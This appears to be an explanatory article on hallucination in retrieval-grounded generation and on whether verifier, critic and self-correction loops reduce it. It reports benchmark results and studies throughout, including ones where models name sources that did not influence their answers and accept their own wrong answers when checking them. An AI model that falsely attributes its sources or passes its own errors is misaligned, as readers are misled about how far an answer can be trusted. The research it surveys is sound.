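# The limits of verifier and critic loops against hallucination in grounded generation

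## Grounded generation and the checking loop

In grounded generation, a large language model answers questions using a source it is given, such as retrieved documents, an uploaded file or an image. A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word. It can answer many questions from what it learned in training, but in grounded generation the source should support the answer. Companies use this method to answer questions from their own contracts, manuals and filings. Its main weakness is hallucination, where the model makes a plausible statement that is false or that the source does not support. Many systems therefore add a second stage, in which one model checks the draft and the same model or another rewrites whatever failed the check.

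The usual way to supply documents is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), describes its simplest version. A user asks a question q. A retriever, or search program, turns q and the passages in a collection C into embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. It then fetches the k passages nearest to q. The system puts those passages, D, into the model's prompt along with the question, often with an instruction to cite each passage by number. The generator, the model that writes the draft, then produces an answer y conditioned on q and D. The passages change which next words are probable, but the model's learned knowledge still affects those probabilities, and no step confines the answer to D.

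Newer "agentic" systems can search several times before answering. The model writes a query, adds the results to a working memory, and uses that memory to choose the next query, until it issues a stop action or reaches a fixed limit of steps. This lets it search again if the first search returns irrelevant passages, which a one-shot system cannot do. Mishra and colleagues point out that this also creates a new source of error, because a mistake that enters the memory early can carry through every later step.

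An answer can be judged by whether its source supports it and by whether it is true. Suppose a lighthouse museum's leaflet gives 1871 as the year the lighthouse opened, but the builder's records show that it opened in 1872. An assistant that answers "1871" from the leaflet is faithful to its source but wrong. If it answers "1872", perhaps because the correct year was in the generator's training data, the answer is true but unsupported. A checker that has only the leaflet will pass the false year and reject the true one. Which standard matters more depends on the use. A lawyer summarising a contract needs to know what is in it, including any mistakes, whereas the museum's visitor presumably wants the real year.

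### Where errors enter

Errors can begin with a search that returns nothing relevant. The model should then abstain, meaning decline to answer, or ask the user a question. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) tested whether models do this. Three models answered 14 financial questions in three wordings each, for a total of 126 answers. With properly labelled data, they gave 7 wrong answers. When a lookup tool returned a thin record, whose only figure was not the quantity requested, they gave 96 wrong answers. In a larger set of 162 answers from thin data, a model asked the user a question only once. Even on precisely worded questions, 26 of 42 answers applied the user's term to a figure that measured something else. Because the figure did appear in the record, a citation to it would have looked sound.

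Of five other models given the same questions, four were each wrong in 99 to 113 of 126 answers, but GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong in 38 and mostly flagged the gap or asked. So the fault is not a fixed property of language models. Renaming the data fields to describe what they measured helped only where the new name revealed a different company, scheme, plan or method.

A search can also find the right document but return it with others that look similar. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) describes a test of this by Seekr, a company that sells software for tracing answers to their sources. Seekr asked two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. Given only the correct statement, Llama was right on 95.0% and Qwen on 92.5%. When Seekr added similar statements from other years alongside the correct one, accuracy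 fell to 85.0% for Llama and 87.5% for Qwen. When the system had to search the whole collection, accuracy on the questions the models answered was 37.1% and 30.4%, mostly because retrieval had selected the wrong record.

Out of 80 questions, the fall in the middle condition is eight questions for Llama and four for Qwen. This is weak evidence for any particular rate, both models are old, and Seekr has a product to sell. The comparison is still sensible, because the neighbouring statements were what changed between the first two conditions. Seekr's claim that its attribution method shows which document shaped each answer needs more caution, because a wrong figure may match another document by accident.

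*GT-FENG* (2026) shows that a finding that a model "used the wrong document" depends partly on what the evaluator compares the answer with. In nine models' answers about Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, it finds 575 wrong answers that seemed to match only other states' values. Comparing the answers with a wider set of reference records cut the number to 325. Judging by a test against shuffled answers, about 40% of that drop reflected a real association with the asked state's own records, and four of the nine models accounted for most of it. In a separate set of questions on law that exists in several versions, the share of wrong answers matching only another version was 1.0%, 79.5% or 65.6%, depending on which of three reference sets was used.

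Having the right passage in the prompt does not guarantee that it affects the answer. Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, kept the information about a company fixed and surrounded it with 2,000 to 128,000 tokens of unrelated text (a token is a word or piece of a word). The models could still find a risk disclosure when asked for it directly, but its influence on their investment judgments fell to the level of experimental noise. With more capable models, this took more surrounding text. Restating the disclosure in a short, structured form next to the point of decision restored its effect, which suggests that the layout of the prompt is part of the cause.

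The generator can also introduce errors from its learned knowledge, answering from the passage and then adding a detail that usually goes with such facts but is missing from this source. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, reports that models frequently add unsupported information or contradict the passage, even when the context is relevant. When the source conflicts with what the model has learned, the model sometimes follows what it has learned.

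A cited passage may fail to support its sentence, which a reader can discover by looking it up. It may also support the sentence but have played no part in producing it, which looking it up will not reveal. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests whether each piece of outside information influenced the answer and whether the model named it as an influence. Naming a piece that had no influence is a false attribution, and leaving out one that did is an omission. A model that names every source scores 0.50, as does one that names none, so a model cannot appear honest about its sources by doing either. A false attribution misleads even when the sentence is true and supported, because the reader takes the answer to depend on the document when it would have been the same without it.

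### One answer through a revision loop

A revision loop repeats checking and rewriting until the checker stops objecting or the system reaches a limit. The lighthouse example shows how the parts work. A visitor asks about going there in winter. The front of this year's leaflet lists the winter opening hours (Saturdays and Sundays, 11 to 3), the lack of a lift, and a rule that the only dogs allowed are assistance dogs. The back lists admission as £6 for adults and free for children under five. The collection still contains last year's leaflet, which gives a 10 o'clock opening. We assume that this year's leaflet is correct on all these points, so a claim about them is true exactly when that leaflet supports it.

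Suppose the generator drafts this answer: "In winter the lighthouse opens at weekends, from 10 to 3. Adults pay £6 and children under five go free. There is no lift. Dogs are welcome, and parking is free." A language model splits the draft into seven claims, which are single factual statements that make sense on their own. The system then searches for evidence on each claim and passes both to the verifier, a model or program that decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

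*SEVA* (2026) presents one such verifier and gives an example of this step. The claim is that a study involved 500 participants from 12 countries, but the source reports 500 volunteers from 8 nations. The verifier compares the two part by part, finds that 500 matches and 12 does not, and labels the claim "Not Attributable". It also identifies the error as a numerical exaggeration and proposes a fix, "Change 12 to 8." A model that describes faults in words for use in revision, as this verifier does here, is a critic. If the model that wrote the draft also checks it, the step is a self-check.

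For the lighthouse, suppose that the search for evidence works imperfectly and the verifier returns these verdicts:

| Claim | Evidence fetched | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens at weekends in winter | This year's leaflet, front | Accept | Correct |
| Winter hours are 10 to 3 | Last year's leaflet | Accept | False acceptance |
| Adults pay £6 | This year's leaflet, front only | Reject | False alarm |
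| Children under five go free | This year's leaflet, front only | Reject | False alarm |
| There is no lift | This year's leaflet, front | Accept | Correct |
| Dogs are welcome | This year's leaflet, front | Reject | Correct |
| Parking is free | Nothing about parking | Reject | Correct |

A false acceptance occurs when the verifier passes a claim that is wrong or unsupported. Here the search returned the old leaflet to the verifier, as it had to the generator, so the verifier accepted the old hours. A false alarm occurs when the verifier rejects a claim that is correct and supported. Both false alarms in the table occurred because a search missed the price list.

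Precision is the share of rejected claims that are actually bad. The verifier rejected four claims and two of them were bad, so precision is 2/4, or 50%. Recall is the share of bad claims that the verifier rejects. There were three bad claims (the hours, the dogs and the parking) and the verifier rejected two, so recall is 2/3, or about 67%. Neither figure means much without the other. A verifier that rejected all seven claims would have perfect recall but a precision of 3/7, and it would leave the visitor with no answer.

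The reviser, the model that rewrites the draft, then handles the four rejected claims. It corrects the rule about dogs and removes the prices and the parking because it finds no support for them. The new draft reads: "In winter the lighthouse opens at weekends, from 10 to 3. There is no lift, and only assistance dogs may enter." The system splits this draft into claims and judges them again, because a rewrite can introduce claims that no one has checked. This time the verifier accepts every claim, and the loop ends.

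The visitor gets an answer with one error instead of three, but the answer omits the price, and the visitor arrives an hour before the door opens. Another round would change nothing unless the search returned different evidence. The loop stops when the verifier flags no more errors, even if the answer still contains some. We therefore need to measure how good real verifiers are and how their mistakes affect the text over several rounds.

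### How often grounded answers fail

FACTS Grounding, a 2024 benchmark from Google DeepMind, has 1,719 examples, each with a document and a request that the model must answer from that document. At its launch, three language models judged each response, first on whether it dealt with the request and then on whether the document supported it. A response passes only if it is fully grounded. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, which led the wider set of FACTS tests, scored 69.0% (± 2.1 points) on grounding. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that follows AI leaderboards. Stronger models have appeared since.

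A correct response that misses the user's request also counts as a failure, so GPT-5.2's 24% failure rate is not necessarily the share of its answers that contained hallucinations. The rate is also measured per answer rather than per claim. If every failure came from an unsupported claim, and each answer held ten claims that failed independently, an error rate of about 2.7% per claim would make 24% of answers fail. Small error rates add up over a long answer, which is one reason systems check each claim separately.

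The other widely cited measure is the hallucination leaderboard run by Vectara, which sells retrieval software. Models summarise supplied documents, and an automatic detector checks the summaries for statements that the documents do not support. Vectara has replaced the original test set with a larger and harder one, meant to challenge models of the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generation. Rates from the two sets are not comparable, and the low rates still quoted from the old set are weak evidence of how current systems perform on difficult documents.

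Any rate of this kind also reflects the detector's mistakes. Let h be the true share of bad summaries, r the detector's recall, and f the share of good summaries it wrongly rejects. The reported rate is then rh + f(1 − h). With invented but plausible values of 5% for h, 80% for r and 5% for f, the reported rate would be 8.75%, and more than half of that would be false alarms. Tamber and colleagues, who work on the leaderboard, cite the limits of current detectors as a reason for their newer work on it.

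Seekr objects in a white paper that Vectara measures "a single condition that has been mostly solved", because the model is given the right document and does not have to find it. The objection about retrieval is fair, and Seekr's own results support it. "Mostly solved" is harder to reconcile with FACTS Grounding, where the model is also given the document and about a quarter of responses still failed even at the best scores.

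Tests of whole products also cover the search step. In an early one, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford examined legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters as they stood in 2024. They found hallucinations in between 17% and 33% of answers, counting both incorrect statements of law and citations that did not support the statements they accompanied. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM reporting tasks on a collection of 300 documents about TikTok litigation and policy in the US. They annotated the output sentence by sentence and found at least one hallucination in 30% of the outputs.

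Researchers hold four main views on how to handle errors at this level. Some argue that checking a claim against a source is easier than writing the answer, so a good verifier can catch much of what the generator gets wrong. More sceptical researchers hold that a model cannot reliably find its own mistakes, and that a loop helps only if it brings in outside evidence. A third group would rather change the training so that it rewards the generator less for guessing. A fourth accepts that some errors will always get through and wants the system to show users how much doubt remains.

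## The case that checking is easier than writing

To answer the lighthouse visitor, a model has to choose which facts to include, get each one right and put them into sentences. To check the claim "Dogs are welcome", a verifier only has to compare it with one line of the leaflet and return a yes or a no. The claim itself shows what to look for. The case for checking loops is that if judging a claim is a smaller task than composing an answer, a model can catch errors it made while writing.

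A verifier can also work under better conditions than the generator. Its prompt may hold only one claim and one passage, whereas the generator often reads a long prompt, where Liu found that a relevant passage can lose its influence. A developer can train a small model only to check, or run the same check several times. The verifier does not need the right answer. If it rejects the 10 o'clock opening, the system can search again or leave the hours out.

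### A bound on the error rate

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give part of this argument a mathematical form. They divide all plausible responses into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. A model gives each response some probability, and its generation error rate, g, is the total probability that it gives to errors. The same probabilities can also serve as a judge, which accepts a response if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The test for this judge is half valid responses from the training distribution and half errors picked at random. Let j be the share of the test that it gets wrong. If the training data contain no errors, then

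g ≥ 2j − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the shares of training text and of the model's own output that the judge accepts. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. When both terms are small, the model generates errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges responses.

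This holds for both mistakes that the judge can make. It accepts an error only if the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. That error makes up just 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to g as to j. If the judge rejects a share b of the valid responses, this adds b/2 to j, because valid responses are half of the test. Calibration then requires about the same share b of the model's output to fall below the threshold. Very little of that output can be valid, since there are only |V| valid responses and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Almost all of it must therefore be errors, so a judging error of b/2 comes with a generation error of about b.

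If a person's birthday was missing from the training data, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, so the generator is wrong 364 times in 365. The judge rejects every date because 1/365 is just under the threshold of 1/364. It is wrong on only half of the test, because the true date makes up half of the test and the errors make up the rest.

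The advantage shrinks as the number of options falls. For multiple-choice questions with C options, the factor of 2 becomes 2(1 − 1/C), which equals 1 when there are two options. The bound therefore gives no reason to think that checking whether the lighthouse has a lift is easier than stating whether it has one.

The bound also gives a revision loop less support than the factor of 2 suggests. The errors in the test are random, while the errors in a draft are ones to which the generator gave high probability. A judge that relies on the generator's own probabilities accepts every response above the threshold, including the model's most frequent errors. It could do well on the test and still pass most of what the generator gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues use the bound to explain where hallucinations come from and to argue for scoring models differently, and they do not propose verifiers as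 the remedy.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) traced this gap for invented facts that no model could have seen before, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote 25 facts in each of six categories, paraphrased each fact ten times, and trained two sizes of model from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) on the paraphrases. They then asked each model to name the cure, to say whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and to say whether a wrong candidate was. A model that always answered yes would score 50% on the checking questions.

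Models in every family, at both sizes, learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. For a time, a model could recognise the correct cure but not name it. More training usually closed this gap, but never in the smaller Phi-4 model. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, generation collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and settled at a higher level.

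When the researchers updated the facts by replacing the cure in all the training sentences, the models began naming the new cure but still accepted the old one. The new sentences did not include a statement that the old cure was wrong, and real-world updates seldom include one either. A verifier that relies on its learned knowledge may therefore accept both last year's opening time and this year's.

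Commercial models showed similar patterns. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting gave the right score for 50% of games, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Given one correct and one incorrect score for the same game, it would accept only the correct one 70% of the time and only the incorrect one 2.4% of the time, if its two judgements were independent. More reasoning did not close the gap. On weekly music charts, the models had more trouble rejecting a song that had held the same position in a neighbouring week than rejecting another song from the top ten.

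Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, seem to contradict this. They had models write 128 answers to each question, score their own answers and keep the ones with high scores. Their gap is the resulting gain in accuracy:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here J(f) is the accuracy of a generator f, and f[w(û_g)] is the generator's output after a verifier g has filtered it (g now denotes a model, not an error rate). In a self-check, f and g are the same model. On mathematics problems, larger models gained from this filtering. On 3,610 factual questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the gain was below one percentage point for every Qwen2 model tested. The largest model answered 41.5% correctly, and filtering added at most 0.3 points. Song and colleagues had expected this because a model that lacks a fact has little to check an answer against.

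The two results are compatible because the wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied wrong answers that the models had not written, while Song and colleagues had each model sort its own answers, and whatever made a model produce a wrong answer may also make that answer look right to it. The studies also used different measures. If all 128 answers are wrong, a verifier that rejects all of them gains nothing on Song and colleagues' measure, although a real system could use those rejections to abstain. Song and colleagues also tested older models, without the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Still, a model checking its own draft from memory is closer to their experiment than to Davidson and colleagues'.

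Song and colleagues also tried small sudoku puzzles, where checking a finished grid takes far less computation than solving it. Filtering raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen2 model from about 9% to 26% but did not help the smaller ones, so checking can be easier in principle and still be beyond a particular verifier. When they paired different models on mathematics problems, stronger verifiers brought larger gains, but gains were smaller with stronger generators because their errors were harder to detect. A verifier that works well on a weak model's drafts may therefore do worse on a strong model's.

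None of these experiments gave the verifier a document, and Davidson and colleagues left retrieval out of their tests. In grounded generation, the verifier compares a claim with a passage, which depends more on reading than on recall. The best evidence about this kind of checking comes from systems that do it.

### How the main designs check a draft

The designs below date from 2023 and 2024. Their results come from models of that time, but newer systems still use many of the same steps.

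Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had one model do all the work:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the draft, such as "When does the lighthouse open in winter?"
3. It answers each question in a separate prompt that leaves out the draft.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

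The separate prompts in step 3 matter because a model that can see its draft tends to repeat the errors in it. With Llama 65B, a version of the method that made the comparison in step 4 explicit raised the share of supported facts in biographies from 55.9% to 71.4% and reduced the average number of facts from 16.6 to 12.3. Going by these averages, each biography lost about half a supported fact and almost four unsupported ones.

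The same experiments contain some of the best early evidence that checking is easier than writing. When asked to list people in a given profession who were born in a given city, the model got only about 17% of the names right. When asked a separate question about each person, it answered correctly about 70% of the time.

However, the model did slightly worse on yes-or-no questions than on open ones. On a harder set of lists, precision was 0.19 when the model had to confirm or deny a fact and 0.22 when it had to supply the fact. In a few separate examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with the fact in the question whether or not it was right. A set of 55 questions and a handful of examples are weak evidence, but the likely cause is that a yes-or-no question already contains an answer, which may be wrong. That built-in answer is also part of what makes the question a small task. Step 3 also uses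 no outside evidence, so, as *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out, the method may confirm wrong answers.

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, randomly samples several more answers to the same question from the model and checks each sentence of the main answer against them. If eight of ten samples fail to support "parking is free", the sentence gets an inconsistency score of 0.8. The method relies on invented details varying between samples while well-learned facts recur. It needs no documents, but it can miss an error that the model repeats consistently. If last year's leaflet is in the prompt, all ten samples may give the outdated 10 o'clock opening, and the score will be 0.

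FActScore, from Min and colleagues (2023), splits a text into short claims, fetches passages for each from a source such as Wikipedia, and has a model judge whether the passages support it. The score is the share of claims that are supported. The first lighthouse draft had four good claims out of seven, so a perfect judge with this year's leaflet would give it 57%. SAFE, a 2024 system from Google DeepMind, uses web search instead of a fixed collection. It splits the answer into claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and sets aside those irrelevant to the question. A model then sends several search queries about each remaining claim and decides whether the results support it. Both systems were built to measure accuracy, but the claims they reject can also go to a reviser.

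MiniCheck (2024) uses a small model trained only to decide whether a document supports a claim. Its developers, Tang, Laban and Durrett, used larger models to generate synthetic training examples, including claims that can be confirmed only by combining several parts of a document. Other parts of the system have to supply the document and correct the text.

Checkers can return a score instead of a bare verdict. The system asks whether the passage supports the claim and reads off the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word. The support score is

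s = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.54 and "no" has 0.06, the score is 0.54/0.60, or 0.9. The score leaves out the other 0.40, which the model spread over other words. The developer chooses a threshold below which the system rejects a claim. A higher threshold catches more bad claims but causes more false alarms. A score of 0.9 can be read as meaning that 90% of such claims are supported only if tests have shown that the checker is calibrated. Song and colleagues used a similar score, the probability of the label "Correct", and found it less stable on mathematics than having the model reason before grading.

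### Recent critics and repair systems

A low support score does not show whether the reviser should search again, correct a figure or delete the sentence, so several recent systems try to identify the kind of error. In *RAG-Critic*, Dong, Jin and colleagues (2025) collected errors from RAG systems, arranged them in a hierarchy and trained a critic to recognise them, moving from broad types to specific ones. They used the critic's feedback to choose a series of repair steps, and they report that the method worked on seven datasets.

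Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CRITIC-R1*, trained a critic to review the work of Search-R1, a model that searches while it reasons. The critic returns a verdict (correct, incorrect or unsure), the location of the error, a reason and a suggested fix. They trained it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. The labels came from a stronger model that had the reference answers. The critic's reward is 0.7 for approving a correct answer, 0.5 for rejecting a wrong one, −0.3 for approving a wrong one and −1.0 for rejecting a correct one.

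Under these rewards, if an answer has a probability q of being wrong, rejecting it earns 0.5q − (1 − q) on average, and approving it earns 0.7(1 − q) − 0.3q. The two are equal at q = 0.68. Leaving aside the cases that the stronger model labelled unsure, a critic that maximises its average reward will therefore reject an answer only when it is more than 68% likely to be wrong.

The critic became more cautious after training. Across five question sets, its false alarm rate fell from 12.9% to 4.6%, but its recall also fell, from 33.1% to 17.7%. Answer accuracy still rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points, with gains ranging from 1.3 on TriviaQA to 5.9 on Natural Questions. Before training, the same critic had lowered accuracy on both sets where Xiao and colleagues tried it. A critic can therefore improve accuracy even if it misses most errors, as long as it rarely flags correct answers.

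Xiao and colleagues also trained the generator further on the critic's training examples. On Natural Questions, the retrained generator reached 51.7%, compared with 57.5% for the original generator with the critic, as one would expect if judging is easier to learn than answering. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one document, the two were nearly equal, at 50.5% and 50.6%. The generator had already seen the critic's training examples before this further training, which probably gave the critic an advantage.

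D2R-RAG puts more emphasis on choosing the repair. Hashemifar, Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Factual Errors in RAG under Budget Constraints*, use one model to judge whether the retrieved passages are relevant to the question and whether they support the answer. A separate check compares relations stated in the answer with a database of facts. Simple rules turn the results into a diagnosis, such as insufficient evidence or an unsupported response. A learned policy then chooses one repair, such as rewording the query, fetching more passages or reordering them, and runs the system once more. The policy's reward favours repairs that use little time and memory.

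On FEVER, a set of claims to verify, two versions of the policy raised accuracy from 56.3% to 60.8% and 61.5%. On HotpotQA, they raised exact matches with the reference answer from 36.2% to 39.8% and 40.4%. A simpler system that always fetched 20 passages, without any diagnosis, scored 61.8% on FEVER and 40.6% on HotpotQA. It beat the better version of the policy by only about six claims and two questions, too few to rank them, but the comparison gives no sign that diagnosis improved accuracy beyond what extra evidence could do. *Doctor-RAG* (2026), which also matches repairs to types of error, reports that reasoning and formatting errors are easier to fix than search errors, because fixing a search error means finding the missing evidence.

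The largest gains come from *SERC* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026). The model drafts an answer without documents. The system then searches, and if the draft seems to be about the wrong person or thing, the model starts again from the search results. Otherwise, the system splits each sentence into facts, writes one search query for the whole group and labels each fact supported, contradicted or not found. It keeps the supported facts, corrects the contradicted ones and deletes those it could not find. Finally, the model writes new sentences from the surviving facts without seeing the old ones, so it does not copy the errors back.

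The check on the subject prevents the system from correcting only some of the false facts in a draft. When one draft described Fernando da Costa Novaes, an ornithologist, as a footballer, the system without this check produced a "Brazilian ornithologist and former attacking midfielder".

Kim and colleagues tested SERC on biographies with two small models from 2024. The scores below are FActScores, with the average number of facts in brackets:

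| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Draft without documents | 59.8% (23.9) | 48.5% (21.2) |
| Chain-of-Verification | 55.5% (17.2) | 46.3% (14.9) |
| Chain-of-Verification with search | 72.7% (17.7) | 74.3% (17.5) |
| SERC | 85.7% (18.5) | 81.5% (22.5) |

On average, SERC raised the number of supported facts in a Llama biography from about 14 to 16 and cut unsupported ones from nearly 10 to fewer than 3, so it did more than delete doubtful facts. It also beat Chain-of-Verification when both used the same search tool, which shows that how a system uses evidence makes a difference. But the original drafts were written without any documents, and part of the gain comes from adding retrieval. A loop that starts from an already grounded draft has less room to improve.

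Without search, Chain-of-Verification lowered both models' scores, although Dhuliawala and colleagues had found a clear gain with a different model and different prompts. SERC also lost its advantage when Kim and colleagues turned off search in a test on 20 biographies. Llama's score fell from 68.3% in the draft to 67.0%, and Qwen's from 54.3% to 53.7%. These changes are small and come from few cases, but they are no evidence that checking from memory helped.

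### What the loop needs from its verifier

For a loop to work, the verifier must be accurate on the errors that the generator actually makes. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of a draft's claims are false and that the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones. If it passes 10% of the false claims, about 1.2% of the surviving claims will be false. But a verifier that passes 10% of randomly chosen false claims may pass many more of the generator's own false claims, especially if both models learned the same mistake. If it passes 60% of them, about 6.6% of the surviving claims will be false. A verifier therefore needs to make different mistakes from the generator, as well as being accurate on average.

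Better judgement cannot make up for missing evidence, as last year's leaflet showed. The view that checking is easier than writing therefore depends on the search having found the right source, and finding it may be the harder part of the task.

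## The case that a model cannot check itself

If the lighthouse assistant has only last year's leaflet, it cannot find the new hours by rereading the leaflet. Sceptics of self-checks regard this case as typical. A self-check uses the same weights (the numbers a model learned in training), question and source as the draft, so it has no information that the generator lacked. On this view, a loop can improve an answer only by adding outside evidence.

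### The argument from missing information

The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let T be the truth about a claim and Z everything the generator had: its weights, the question and the source. The model computes its draft, Y, from Z, with some random choices among likely words. Those choices carry no information about the world, so

I(T; Y | Z) = 0

The left side is the information that Y gives about T to someone who already has Z. A self-check's verdict, V, depends only on Z, Y and further random choices, so I(T; V | Z) is also zero, meaning the verdict adds no information about T beyond what Z already contained.

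In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that can correct its answer does not give the correct answer in the first place. They suggested that asking the model to review its answer acts as an extra prompt, which may steer it away from the best response to the original question.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" reports tests in which four models of the time answered a question, reviewed the answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. GPT-3.5 kept most of its mathematics answers, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

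Other researchers had reported large gains from the same method. Huang and colleagues found that some of these gains came from using answer keys to stop the loop as soon as the answer was right, which kept the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the everyday questions this way, but a model that gets another try after each wrong choice would improve even by guessing.

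Another gain from self-correction came from a weak first prompt. The task was to write a text that included every concept on a list, but the original instructions did not clearly ask for all of them. When Huang and colleagues added that request, the first drafts covered 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. They also found that a debate between copies of one model reached 83.0% accuracy on the mathematics problems with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

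The harm depended partly on the wording of the review prompt. When the prompt only asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, the model had one fewer correct answer out of 200 on each set of questions after two rounds, a much smaller loss than some of the others.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no major work in which prompting alone let a model correct itself on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks whose answers were unusually easy to check, such as lists of names, which Chain-of-Verification splits into separate questions. Models could revise their answers well given reliable feedback, so the difficulty lay in producing that feedback.

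Kamoi and colleagues also criticise experiments that give search results to the verifier but not to the generator. If the back of this year's leaflet helps the verifier confirm the price, it might have helped the generator too, so the fair comparison is with a draft written using both sides of the leaflet. But they acknowledge that a draft can sometimes show what to search for. The system may have had no reason to search for parking until the assistant wrote "parking is free".

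### What one pass leaves unused

The equation limits how much information Z contains, but it does not imply that a model uses all of it in one pass. The number 8,051 determines its factors, so multiplying 83 by 97 adds no information in this sense. But multiplying proposed factors can still show that they are wrong. The strict claim that a self-check cannot help therefore holds only if the draft already makes full use of the information the model has.

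Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by planting errors. In one condition, the model's own reply began with a mistake, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, and the model continued from there. In the other, the same mistake appeared in the user's message. A model that corrects the user's version has the knowledge to correct its own. Tsui defined the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

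Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered 97.4% of school mathematics problems when the error came from the user and 65.5% when the error seemed to be its own. Its blind spot on those problems, meaning the relative drop in accuracy, was 1 − 65.5/97.4, or about 33%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%.

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the planted error in the model's reply. This cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The 14 models reached the right answer at these rates:

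| Task | Error in own reply | Error in user's message | Own reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

"Wait" contains no information about arithmetic, so the models must have had knowledge they were not using. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the usual collections of example conversations, the median response contains no phrases such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the medians are 30 and 170. Further training on 5,306 examples with such corrections reduced one small model's blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

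The 64.5% figure applies to planted errors, many of which the model would never have made. When Tsui took errors that three small models had made themselves and presented them as someone else's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. The rest may reflect missing knowledge, which a new label or an extra word cannot supply. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports a similar result for natural errors, with four small models still reaching the right answer in 231 of 2,017 mathematical derivations that contained a mistake, or about 11%. Some of these may have been luck, since a right final answer does not prove that the model noticed the mistake.

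The evidence for self-checks is stronger with newer models, at least on tasks with clear rules. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers without outside help. Averaged over the models, revision improved results on every set of tasks. It worked best on logic puzzles that require meeting several conditions at once, where it removed about 66% of errors and no model changed more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong.

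A model can test a proposed solution to these puzzles one condition at a time, as the argument for checking requires. Across varied reasoning tasks, the gains were also larger where two other models had rated the answers easier to verify. Comparing "Dogs are welcome" with a line in the leaflet looks like this kind of task, but recalling whether an unfamiliar fact is true does not. That difference fits Song and colleagues' finding that filtering answers from memory added almost nothing on factual questions.

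### When the check repeats the error

The most detailed evidence against self-checks comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested six small open models on five sets of questions about medical images. The image was the source, and both the generator and the verifier were given it. Each model answered a question and then, in a fresh prompt, judged whether the proposed answer was correct. That prompt did not present the answer as the model's own, so Tsui's blind spot should have mattered little.

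The models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers. Their averages imply that they also accepted about 81% of correct ones, so an acceptance was weak evidence that an answer was right. Overall, 48.5% of their verdicts were wrong. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and question set, the model accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than it rejected correct ones.

A lenient verifier would accept many wrong answers, including its own. To test whether models are especially likely to accept their own errors, Jin and colleagues had six models each judge the wrong answers of all six, without naming the source. After they adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were, the odds of acceptance were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the verifier was judging its own error.

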